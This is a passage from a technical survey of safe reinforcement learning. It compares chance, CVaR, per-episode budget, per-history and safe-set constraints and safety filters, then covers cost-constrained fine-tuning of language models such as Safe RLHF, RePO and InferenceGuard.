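The effect on reward was mixed. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 while its safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%, but two Lagrangian methods did worse on both measures. On Point Push and Point Goal, the looser limit mostly turned negative rewards into small positive ones. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies, reached 66% safe episodes and a safe reward of 1.2 on Point Goal, close to SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. A well-chosen positive limit can therefore recover much of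 SB-TRPO's advantage on some tasks. But the same limit is useless on Swimmer, while SB-TRPO did reasonably well on nearly all the tasks with a single setting.

### When no policy has zero cost

A zero limit assumes that some policy can avoid violations with certainty. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that random disturbances generally make this impossible unless they are bounded. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which gives some probability to errors of any size. Under this model, a drone that hovers a metre from a wall with a typical position error of 10 centimetres has a roughly one in 10²³ chance of hitting it at a given step, which is negligible in practice but not zero. If the chance of a violation at every step is at least some ε > 0, whatever has happened before, the chance of completing n steps without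 one is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) responds to this difficulty by bounding the probability of leaving the safe region within a finite time. Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, found that a theorem published in 2021 was false. The theorem stated that a system under such noise would stay safe with probability 1. They proved that a related method does guarantee this, but the proof depends on how fast the controller's push grows relative to the noise as the system nears the boundary, and a real motor has a maximum force.

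The objection is weaker against limits that allow a small positive probability of failure. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out that a system under unbounded noise can keep its probability of ever failing below a small ε if the risk of a first failure falls quickly enough over time. This can happen when the noise shrinks as the system settles. The result does not make a limit of exactly zero achievable.

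A defender of the zero limit can reply that no real gust is infinitely strong and that the normal distribution is only a convenience. Certainty is possible again if disturbances are bounded, but *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) explains that an agent facing the worst possible disturbances can stay safe for ever only from a smaller set of states than one facing none. The car in Ma and colleagues' example needs 40 metres to stop. If a wet road might reduce its braking from 5 metres per second squared to 4, it might need 50 metres, so starting 45 metres from an obstacle is no longer certain to be safe.

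Planning for the worst case can also prevent an agent from doing anything useful. Suppose every route carries some risk of a collision and the delivery robot may stay in its depot. Staying there is the only feasible policy under a limit of zero, even if the safest route has a one-in-a-billion chance of collision. SB-TRPO would converge to the same policy, because it uses reward only to choose between policies that tie for the lowest cost. An operator who wants any deliveries has to choose a positive limit.

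## Constraints stricter than an average

An operator who accepts some risk can still require more than a low average cost. They could limit the probability of an accident on a trip, the cost of the worst trips, the cost of every trip, or the remaining risk at each point in the trip. Wachi and colleagues sort the constraints in safe reinforcement learning into seven formulations. In the table, an unsafe state is one the designer rules out, such as contact with an obstacle, and "always" means with probability 1.

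| What the constraint limits | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total over episodes is at most d |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The average number of unsafe steps, with or without discounting, is at most d |
| Probability of any violation | At most a fraction δ of episodes contain an unsafe state |
| Expected cost of each step | The average cost of step t is at most d_t, for every t |
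| Total cost of every episode | The total is always at most d |
| Cost of every step, fixed limit | No step ever costs more than d |
| Cost of every step, changing limit | Step t never costs more than d_t |

Their list of representative methods has 46 entries. Of these, 22 limit the expected total cost, and the other six formulations share the rest.

Wachi and colleagues also prove which formulations can replace others. One formulation converts into another if, for any limit in the first, some choice of limits in the second permits exactly the same policies. The main tool is the remaining budget b, which starts at d and falls with every cost:

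b₀ = d, b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ

Because costs are never negative, keeping every episode's total within d is equivalent to requiring that the cost at every step be at most the budget remaining at that step. Taking averages shows that the expected total stays within d exactly when the expected cost of each step is at most the expected remaining budget. For the probability of a violation, the proof gives only a stricter substitute, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, which comes from the union bound.

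These conversions are weaker than they sound because the step limits they produce depend on the policy or, for limits on every episode, on what has happened so far in the run. Suppose the delivery robot makes two street crossings per trip, and the limit is 0.01 expected collisions in total. One policy takes all of that risk at the first crossing, and another takes all of it at the second. Fixed step limits that permit both policies must allow 0.01 at each crossing, so they also permit a policy with a total of 0.02. Wachi and colleagues consider step-by-step constraints easier to handle than cumulative ones, but an algorithm that accepts only fixed step limits would not solve the converted problem.

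None of the theorems turns a limit on an average into a limit that always holds. The seven formulations also do not include limits on the worst fraction of episodes or limits that apply afresh after every history.

### Capping the probability of a violation

A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode contains any violation:

P(the state is safe at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

Mestres and colleagues treat the limit δ on the probability of a violation as a limit on an average. Each episode scores 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the probability of a violation. Unlike the cost in a CMDP, the score is for the whole episode rather than any one step, but an algorithm can still learn from it by making every action in a violating episode a little less likely. Over many episodes, the effect on harmless actions averages out.

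Their method, RSGF-RL, adjusts the policy by a step u in the space of its parameters. Let F be the probability of a violation minus δ, so that a positive F means the policy breaks the constraint. The algorithm chooses the u closest to the direction that raises reward fastest, subject to

αF + ∇F · u + (β/2)|u|² ≤ 0

∇F is the direction in which F rises fastest, and α and β are positive settings. The constraint restricts how quickly the policy can approach the limit. Suppose the limit δ is 0.01 and the settings allow each update to use up to a tenth of the remaining room. A policy with a violation probability of 0.004 is 0.006 below the limit, so the next policy may go up to 0.0046. A policy at 0.03 is 0.02 over the limit, so the next one must come down to 0.028 or less.

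The guarantee is looser when the values are estimated rather than exact. With high probability, a run that starts from a policy within the limit never exceeds it by more than c̄, which depends on the error and bias of the estimates. If the first policy breaks the limit, the excess shrinks at every update until only c̄ is left. A designer who knew c̄ could lower δ by that amount and meet the original constraint exactly.

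Keeping c̄ small takes a lot of data. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, the estimates should be accurate to within 0.01, and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability. The formula then requires about 226,000 episodes per update to estimate the violation probability. For a network with 100,000 parameters, estimating the gradient requires about 46 billion episodes per update, if each component of a single episode's estimate is at most 1.

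Mestres and colleagues used far less data than the theorem requires, and they acknowledge that their step sizes did not meet its conditions either. Their estimates also had biases that they could not bound tightly. They trained the robots on an expected-cost limit instead of the chance constraint, because a score of 0 or 1 per episode tended to stall learning. The limit was strict enough to imply the chance constraint, up to a small error from discounting, and they added a cost for coming close to the edge of the safe set.

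The resulting policies nevertheless worked well in simulation, where a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second episodes. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. It violated these conditions much less often than a robot trained without constraints and eventually earned about as much reward. On squatting, the method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and a similar amount to PPO-Lagrangian. An ordinary penalty did about as well when its weight was right, but the right weight varied from task to task.

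The policies then ran on physical robots without further training, and a small Crazyflie drone dodged obstacles flying towards it while staying inside its arena. Such demonstrations show that the policies work on hardware, but they can't confirm a small δ, because that would take hundreds of flights without a violation.

A chance constraint still has some of the problems of an average. It averages over conditions, so a 1% cap allows a 10% risk in fog if fog is rare enough. It also does nothing to discourage a second violation in an episode that already has one. The cap δ is hard to interpret without the length of the episode, because small risks add up over many short episodes.

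### Limiting the worst episodes

A constraint on the tail takes the size of a violation into account. Let C be the realised cost of an episode and ε the fraction of worst episodes that matter. Conditional value at risk, the average cost of that fraction, has a formula that is convenient for training:

CVaR_ε = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε }

Suppose 5% of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. For ε = 0.1, the minimum is at η = 0, so the CVaR is 5/0.1 = 50. This is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, half of which have a cost of 100 and half a cost of 0. The policy would violate a CVaR limit of 25, although only 5% of its episodes exceed 25. If the bad episodes had a cost of 1,000 instead, the CVaR would rise to 500, but the share of episodes above 25 would still be 5%.

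To train a policy, an algorithm can set η to the cost that a fraction ε of recent episodes exceed, treat max(0, C − η)/ε as the cost, and apply a Lagrangian or trust-region method. The designer has to choose both ε and the limit.

When all accidents have the same cost, a CVaR constraint adds nothing to a limit on the average. If a trip costs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p is below ε, the average cost of the worst fraction ε of trips is p/ε. Limiting this to 0.1 for the worst tenth of trips is the same as limiting the average over all trips to 0.01, so the delivery robot would still toss its coin. The constraint becomes useful when some accidents are worse than others and the cost reflects how bad they are.

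CVaR is also hard to estimate when ε is small. With ε = 0.02, only two episodes in a batch of 100 carry information about the tail. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which they can estimate from every episode. Their starting point is a cap on how often the cost exceeds the limit, P(C > d) ≤ ε, which is a limit on a quantity known as value at risk. By Cantelli's inequality, any distribution satisfies this cap if

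μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d

For ε = 0.1, the mean has to be at least three standard deviations below the limit. For ε = 0.02, it has to be at least seven, compared with about two if costs followed a normal distribution. The condition is strict because it has to cover every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Any policy that meets it also meets the CVaR limit for the same d and ε, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the cap on how often the cost exceeds d.

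To control σ, the algorithm needs the average of C², which is not a plain sum of step costs. But if the episode has already cost y, a further cost c raises the square by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

Tangri and Calliess add the running total y to the state and treat this increase as a second cost, so a violation counts for more when y is already high. Their algorithm, Canary, otherwise follows CPO and has a similar worst-case bound, which also becomes very loose as γ approaches 1.

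The tests used ε = 0.02 and 30 runs per task. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a battery budget, PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. CPO here constrains the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit, and CVaR-CPO constrains CVaR.

| Task and limit | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% cap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
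| EcoAnt, 150 | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt, 150 | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal, 100 | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal, 100 | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the safest method but earned much less reward than an unconstrained agent, which scored 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal but exceeded the limit in more than half of its episodes. Canary scored only 4 on PointGoal, a drop similar to the one Tetteh and Fleming found when they tightened the constraint on navigation tasks.

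On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended slightly outside the Cantelli condition, so the proof that the condition implies the 2% cap did not apply. Most runs stayed under 2% anyway, because fewer of their episodes exceeded the limit than in the worst case the inequality allows for. The costs were still far from normally distributed. On EcoAnt, the limit was about six standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution would have underestimated the share of episodes over the limit by a factor of about two million.

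Canary's estimates are steadier than the alternatives only if many episodes have some cost, as with battery use. If the only cost comes from rare collisions, most batches contain no cost, and the mean and standard deviation are as hard to estimate as the tail.

### Budgets that every episode must respect

Some limits allow no exceptions. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car cannot run on expected fuel. They require the running total of cost to stay within a budget B at every step, with probability 1:

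P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t) = 1

The words "for every t" matter when costs can be negative, as when the car refuels. Without them, a plan could keep the total within the tank's capacity at the end of the journey even though the car would run out of fuel halfway.

Under this constraint, a good policy has to account for how much of the limit has already been used. Suppose the delivery robot has 30 watt-hours for a trip in two legs. The first leg uses 5 or 20, depending on traffic. The second uses 25 by a fast route or 10 by a slow one. A policy that depends only on the robot's position must always take the slow route, because the fast one would sometimes drain the battery. A policy that also depends on the battery level can take the fast route whenever the first leg used only 5.

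McMahan and Zhu therefore make the running total of costs part of the state. They list every combination of state and total that the agent can reach when the total starts at zero, and remove any action whose highest possible cost would break the budget. The result is an ordinary MDP, which any standard method can solve. The policy doesn't need to be random, since for every random policy some deterministic one incurs no more cost and earns at least as much reward.

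Sauté RL is one of two methods that Wachi and colleagues list for limiting the total cost of every episode. It is a budget-in-state method of the kind that Tetteh and Fleming tested. It penalises overspending instead of removing actions, so it does not need to know beforehand what each action could cost. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the agent encounters the penalty only by overspending, and Wachi and colleagues describe the method as safe only after training has converged. Even then, if the penalty is moderate, the agent may do better by accepting a small risk of overspending.

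With discounting, an unused budget of this kind grows, because the update for b divides by γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 1 becomes 2.7 after 100 steps and about 150 after 500. A battery's charge does not grow when unused, so the designer should use an undiscounted sum for it.

The problem's difficulty depends on how many different total costs are possible. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 10 and an episode has 100 steps, there are at most 1,001 totals. If costs have many decimal places, the number of totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit is a special case. At each step the agent takes an item or leaves it, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two budgets,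 even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard.

They also give approximation algorithms that run in polynomial time as long as no single cost is too large. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the optimum but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount. For a battery, the designer can hold that amount in reserve. Doing so may greatly reduce the reward, though, because the best achievable reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only route to a customer takes exactly 30 watt-hours, a budget of 29.9 rules out the delivery.

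A cost limit that must hold in every episode works better for resource use than for accidents. If a collision has a cost of 1, any limit below 1 bans collisions, and a limit of 1 allows one in every episode.

### Limits that apply after every history

An expected-cost limit applies once, at the start of an episode. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply one at every point along the way. After any history h that the policy can produce, ending in state s, they require

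expected discounted cost from now on, given h ≤ θ(s)

where θ(s) is a limit for that state. A robot that reaches a crowded square must then have an acceptable risk from that moment on, however safe the trip looked at the depot. This deals with fog, provided that the state records the weather, since clear days no longer offset foggy ones. It can also rule out the delivery robot's coin toss. If "on the short route" is a state with a limit of 0.01, its risk of 0.02 is too high, even though the average at the depot is acceptable.

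Policies that depend only on the current state are no longer good enough. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃. There, action b has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action a has neither. The cost limits are θ(s₁) = 0 and θ(s₂) = θ(s₃) = 1. A policy without memory must behave the same way in s₃ whichever state came first, so the limit at s₁ forces it to always choose a, and its reward is 0. A policy with memory can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, which meets every limit and has an expected reward of γ/2.

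Even finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes every clause in a list true. Each variable becomes a state that the agent can reach through several clauses, and a memoryless policy's action in that state fixes the variable's value. An agent with memory can treat the same variable as true after one clause and false after another, which satisfiability doesn't permit. This freedom suggests why the control problem is easier with memory.

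Gan and Mandal's algorithm uses this freedom. For each state, it keeps a set of pairs of expected future reward and expected future cost. The set starts as a square large enough to hold every possible pair. The algorithm then repeatedly removes any pair whose cost is above θ(s), and any pair that no choice of action could produce from the immediate reward and cost and the pairs still kept for the next states. The remaining pairs are the achievable ones.

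The agent starts by picking the pair with the highest reward as its target. At each step it chooses action probabilities that achieve the target and adopts a new target for whichever state comes next. In the example, it arrives in s₃ with the target (0, 0) after s₁ and (1, 1) after s₂. It therefore only needs to remember two numbers, although the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

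The algorithm rounds the sets to a grid so that it finishes in a limited time. The resulting policy earns within ε of the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most a tolerance δ. For a fixed γ, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. But with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the grid has about four million points per state for γ = 0.9 and 40 billion for γ = 0.99. Gan and Mandal's software avoids checking every point, but their worked example has only four states and five actions. The method also requires known transition probabilities, and each additional type of cost adds a dimension to the grid.

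The designer has to set a limit for every state, which takes some knowledge of what is achievable from each. In Haviv's example, the controller had to be too careful because of a bad region it had already avoided. Setting a limit after every history would let it take the $20 option. But the designer would have to allow 20% of time in bad states inside the bad region, where nothing better is possible, and at least 15% at the start. Each limit still applies to an average over what may happen next, so a single run can far exceed it.

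### Safe sets

For a collision that must never happen, the designer can stop adding up costs and ask from which states the agent can still avoid one. These states make up the safe set. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds it with a safety margin g(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For the car making an emergency stop, g could be the distance to the obstacle. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin on the way ahead if the car does its best from s:

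V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The car needs 40 metres to stop, so V = 20 when it is 60 metres away. At 30 metres, V = −10, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. If there can be disturbances, such as gusts of wind, the formula uses the worst one for each action.

Exact calculation requires a model of the system and a grid over its states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid for a six-variable system has a trillion points. Ganai and colleagues instead train a neural network from experience. Random systems rarely have a sharp boundary between safe states and states where a violation is inevitable, so their network estimates φ(s), the probability of ever violating the constraint from s. This probability is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals the expected value of φ at the next state.

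The paper's method, RESPO, uses φ* (the value of φ under a safest policy) to set the agent's objective. Where φ* is 0, the agent maximises reward subject to zero expected cost. Where φ* is 1, it ignores reward and minimises total cost until it returns to the safe set, if it can. An earlier method minimised only the largest future violation, so an agent that had already made a large one gained little by recovering. Where φ* is between 0 and 1, RESPO weights reward by 1 − φ* and cost by φ*. RESPO does not require a chosen cost limit, but in these intermediate states the units of cost affect the balance between reward and cost, as they do with a fixed penalty.

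In tests on Safety Gym and other simulated tasks, RESPO usually earned the most reward of the safe methods. It committed few violations, and none in one running task. On a button-pressing task, one competitor earned slightly more reward but committed over three times as many violations. In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. They never touched the walls, usually stayed the required half a metre apart, and left communication range only when the tunnel forced them to. Ganai and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy under certain assumptions. They leave the problem of limiting violations during training to later work.

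Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and safety in a single value. Apart from terms that vanish as γ approaches 1, the value of an action is

min { reward now + value of the next state, K × safety value }

where K is a scaling factor. Rewards are never negative, so an action that keeps the agent in the safe set has a value of at least zero, while one that could take it outside has a negative value. Even a very large reward can't compensate, because the safety value caps the total. Inside the safe set the cap should not interfere, which requires a large K. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 per step and a smallest safety value of 0.1, the proof needs K to be at least 1,010. As that smallest value approaches zero, the required K grows without bound.

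Rao and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, training finds the best policy that never leaves the safe set, whatever the disturbance. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learned values settle close to ones that already produce a safe policy. The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, and the designer has to tune K by trial and error.

On 11 simulated tasks with an adversary pushing the robot, the average cost never exceeded 0.03 in 1,500 test episodes per task. Lagrangian methods and PCPO had higher costs on most tasks, though a limit of zero put them at a disadvantage. All the tasks involved balancing, walking or running, so the results are little evidence of performance in navigation, where stricter constraints have tended to reduce reward severely.

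### Safety filters

A safety filter uses the safe set while the system is running. It checks whether each action the policy proposes would keep the agent in the safe set, and if not, replaces it with a safe one. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and chooses an action ten times a second, so it covers two metres between choices. At 45 metres from the obstacle, the filter lets the car keep its speed, because 43 metres is enough to stop. At 41 metres, the filter makes it brake.

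The filter works with any policy, including one that is retrained later. It needs no cost limit and can protect the system during and after training. But it is only as good as its model or its learned safety value. On a wet road, where the car needs 50 metres to stop, a filter built for a dry road would let it drive on with only 45 metres left.

Filters can also interfere with the task. A policy that doesn't account for safety may repeatedly move the system towards the edge of the safe set, and Rao and colleagues note that a filter that acts only at that edge causes jerky, repeated interventions. Control barrier functions make the interventions smoother by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. If the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step, a 20-metre margin can fall no lower than 18 metres in one step, so the car starts to slow down earlier. This requires a calculation at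 every step, and Ganai and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to find a barrier function for a general nonlinear system. The region a barrier function certifies as safe may also be much smaller than the true safe region.

In Rao and colleagues' tests, a simple filter had an average cost of 0.05 or less on nine of the 11 tasks. On the other two, which were walking tasks with speed limits, its average costs were 0.35 and 0.21, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the combined method, so a learned filter does not guarantee low costs either. The simple filter also often received much less reward than the combined method, such as 1,170 against 3,267 on Hopper.

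### What the designer still has to choose

Chance constraints, tail constraints, per-episode budgets and limits that apply after every history still require designers to choose at least one limit, and some require more than one. Designers of safe-set methods and filters instead have to define failure and decide how strong a disturbance the system must withstand.

| Constraint | What it promises | What it needs | What it costs | Numbers to choose |
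|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | At most a fraction δ of episodes contain a violation | Many episodes, since violations are rare | Stricter stand-ins during training; no control over severity | δ and the episode length |
| CVaR | The worst fraction ε of episodes averages at most d | Enough episodes to see the tail | Unsteady training when ε is small | d and ε |
| Cantelli condition | At most a fraction ε of episodes exceed d, for any cost distribution | Costs in many episodes | Often much of the reward | d and ε |
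| Budget for every episode | No episode exceeds B | The running total in the state; known worst-case costs for a strict guarantee | NP-hard in general; cautious use of the budget | B |
| Limit after every history | Expected future cost is acceptable from every point reached | Known transition probabilities; a little memory | Heavy computation; single runs can still exceed the limit | A limit for every state |
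| Safe set | The agent never leaves the states from which it can avoid failure | A safety measure for each state; a model or extensive training | The strict guarantee, once neural networks replace exact calculation | No cost limit; a definition of failure and the size of disturbances |
| Safety filter | The same, for any policy | A model or a learned safety value at run time | Abrupt interventions and lower reward | No cost limit; a definition of failure and the size of disturbances |

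## Average-cost limits in the training of language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used expected-cost limits when fine-tuning language models, which means training existing models further to improve their answers. The prompt is the starting state, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the finished answer ends the episode. Only the prompt and the model's random choice of tokens vary, so a limit on expected cost applies to the average cost over prompts and answers.

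### Safe RLHF

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model trains to earn high scores. One score then has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a detailed answer would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

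They therefore asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities separately. The workers labelled each answer safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when one ranking had to cover both. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, while the harmlessness rankings and labels train a cost model C. A positive cost means the answer is probably harmful, and a negative cost means it is probably safe.

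Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

They used the Lagrangian method, with an update that applies to the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k (J_c − d)

Here J_c is a moving average of recent costs, and α sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ stays positive and changes faster when it is large. With α = 0.04 and average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises λ by 8% if λ is 1, but by 0.8% if λ is 0.1. Because λ shrinks while costs are within the limit, it rises more slowly after a long time there if harmful answers return.

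Three rounds of the method, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. On a test set consisting mostly of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4 also rated Beaver-v3 more helpful than Alpaca.

The constraint explains only part of the improvement, because before the second and third rounds the researchers looked for prompts that defeated the latest model and added them to the training data. Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by also training with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. None balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier did.

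The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Dai and colleagues list these values among the training settings and do not explain them. They can still be interpreted, because the cost model's training assumes that

P(answer is harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 then means an even chance of harm, and a cost of −3 means a chance of about 5%. The share of harmful answers depends on how the costs are distributed, so an average cost of −3 does not mean that 5% of answers are harmful. Each round also used a newly trained cost model, so −3 may have meant something different in the third round than in the second.

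### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones when costs are averaged. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

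Under the formula for the probability of harm, lowering the cost of an answer from −5 to −15 reduces its probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.00003%, which makes little practical difference. But under an average-cost limit, that reduction lets the cost of another answer rise from −5 to 5, where its probability of harm is 99.3%.

Because costs can be negative, a limit on the average cost also doesn't cap how often the model gives harmful answers. Suppose a model's answers always cost −10 on ordinary prompts and 5 on hostile ones. The model meets a limit of 0 as long as at most two thirds of prompts are hostile, even though it answers every hostile prompt harmfully. Adding ordinary prompts to the training data makes the limit easier to meet, even if the model's answers don't change. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix of prompts in every round, which would have changed how strict a given limit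 was.

Peng and colleagues checked whether compensation affects training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. Further training under the average limit made it no safer. Their own method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), removes the credit by replacing C with max(0, C):

maximise E[R] − λ E[max(0, C)]

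The multiplier λ can never fall, just as with a limit of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it. Every answer in a batch trains the model to be more helpful, and the harmful ones also train it to reduce the cost.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. Under the cost model, an answer is safe if its cost is at most zero. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts.

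| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
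| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO have similar average costs, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers have a cost above zero, compared with 3.9% of RePO's, as one would expect if safe answers were offsetting harmful ones in the average. On Llama, the average costs are far apart, so offsetting may explain only part of the difference. RePO's extra safety did not reduce helpfulness, since its average reward rose slightly on both models, while Safe RLHF's fell.

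### Constraints on individual examples

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) also moves away from average limits, giving each training example its own constraint. It reports fewer large violations on three small tasks, including instruction following and tool calling.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a safe model for a new task, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. The method keeps 5,000 prompts with known safe answers and measures the loss Δ, the amount by which fine-tuning lowers each answer's log-probability. The constraint allows at most 5% of the answers to have a loss above 0.1, which is a fall of about 10% in the answer's probability.

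A count of violations gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve, so they use a stricter condition:

average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)) ≤ 0.05

An answer exactly at the threshold counts as 1, and one with a loss of 0.6 counts as 6. If every violation were that large, only about 0.8% of answers could violate the threshold. Answers that became more likely count as zero, so they don't offset losses on other answers. When an ordinary training step would break the condition, the algorithm makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. The guarantee assumes exact values, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from small batches.

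Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, using 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences.

### A test before release

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the final model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. They hold back some prompts, score the trained model's answers to them, and accept the model only if

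mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m ≤ limit

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on δ, the permitted probability of accepting a model that breaks the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter version of the limit.

In 30 trials on a small Qwen model with δ = 0.1, none of the resulting models broke the limit. Thirty successes are just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. A second experiment, on Llama 3.2 3B, used five limits from 0 down to −12. The new method met all five, but Safe RLHF did not meet the limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

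The test makes the average cost more certain without making the constraint stricter. With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the margin is only about 0.2. A model with a cost of −10 on nine prompts in ten and 5 on the tenth has an average cost of −8.5, so it would easily pass under a limit of 0. The guarantee also assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. This is a more serious problem for language models than for most robots, because some users deliberately look for prompts that produce harmful answers.

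### A budget for every answer

Another approach leaves the trained model unchanged and controls each answer as the model writes it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which gives every answer its own cost budget and keeps the remaining budget in the state, as some methods for robots do. The language model generates many 32-token continuations. InferenceGuard heavily penalises any that use up the budget, keeps the best quarter and repeats the process. If costs are available only for finished answers, a small network predicts whether the budget will last.

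Costs are assumed never to be negative, so a safe opening cannot cancel the cost of a harmful ending, and a safe answer to one user cannot cancel the cost of a harmful answer to another.

The theorem behind "almost surely" concerns an ideal version with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, it must stay within the budget with probability 1, because any chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. But the theorem does not show that such a policy exists for every prompt, or that a search over a few hundred continuations will find it.

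With a budget of 10, all answers stayed within the budget when the starting model was Beaver-v3, which already had safety training. When the starting model was Alpaca-7B, which had none, 91.04% did. That rate is high for a model without safety training, but about one answer in eleven still exceeded the budget.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also keeps the model frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model is writing. Such methods have an advantage over a robot's safety filter because a system can discard a bad draft before anyone reads it, whereas a robot cannot take back a movement.

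### When the cost is a learned score

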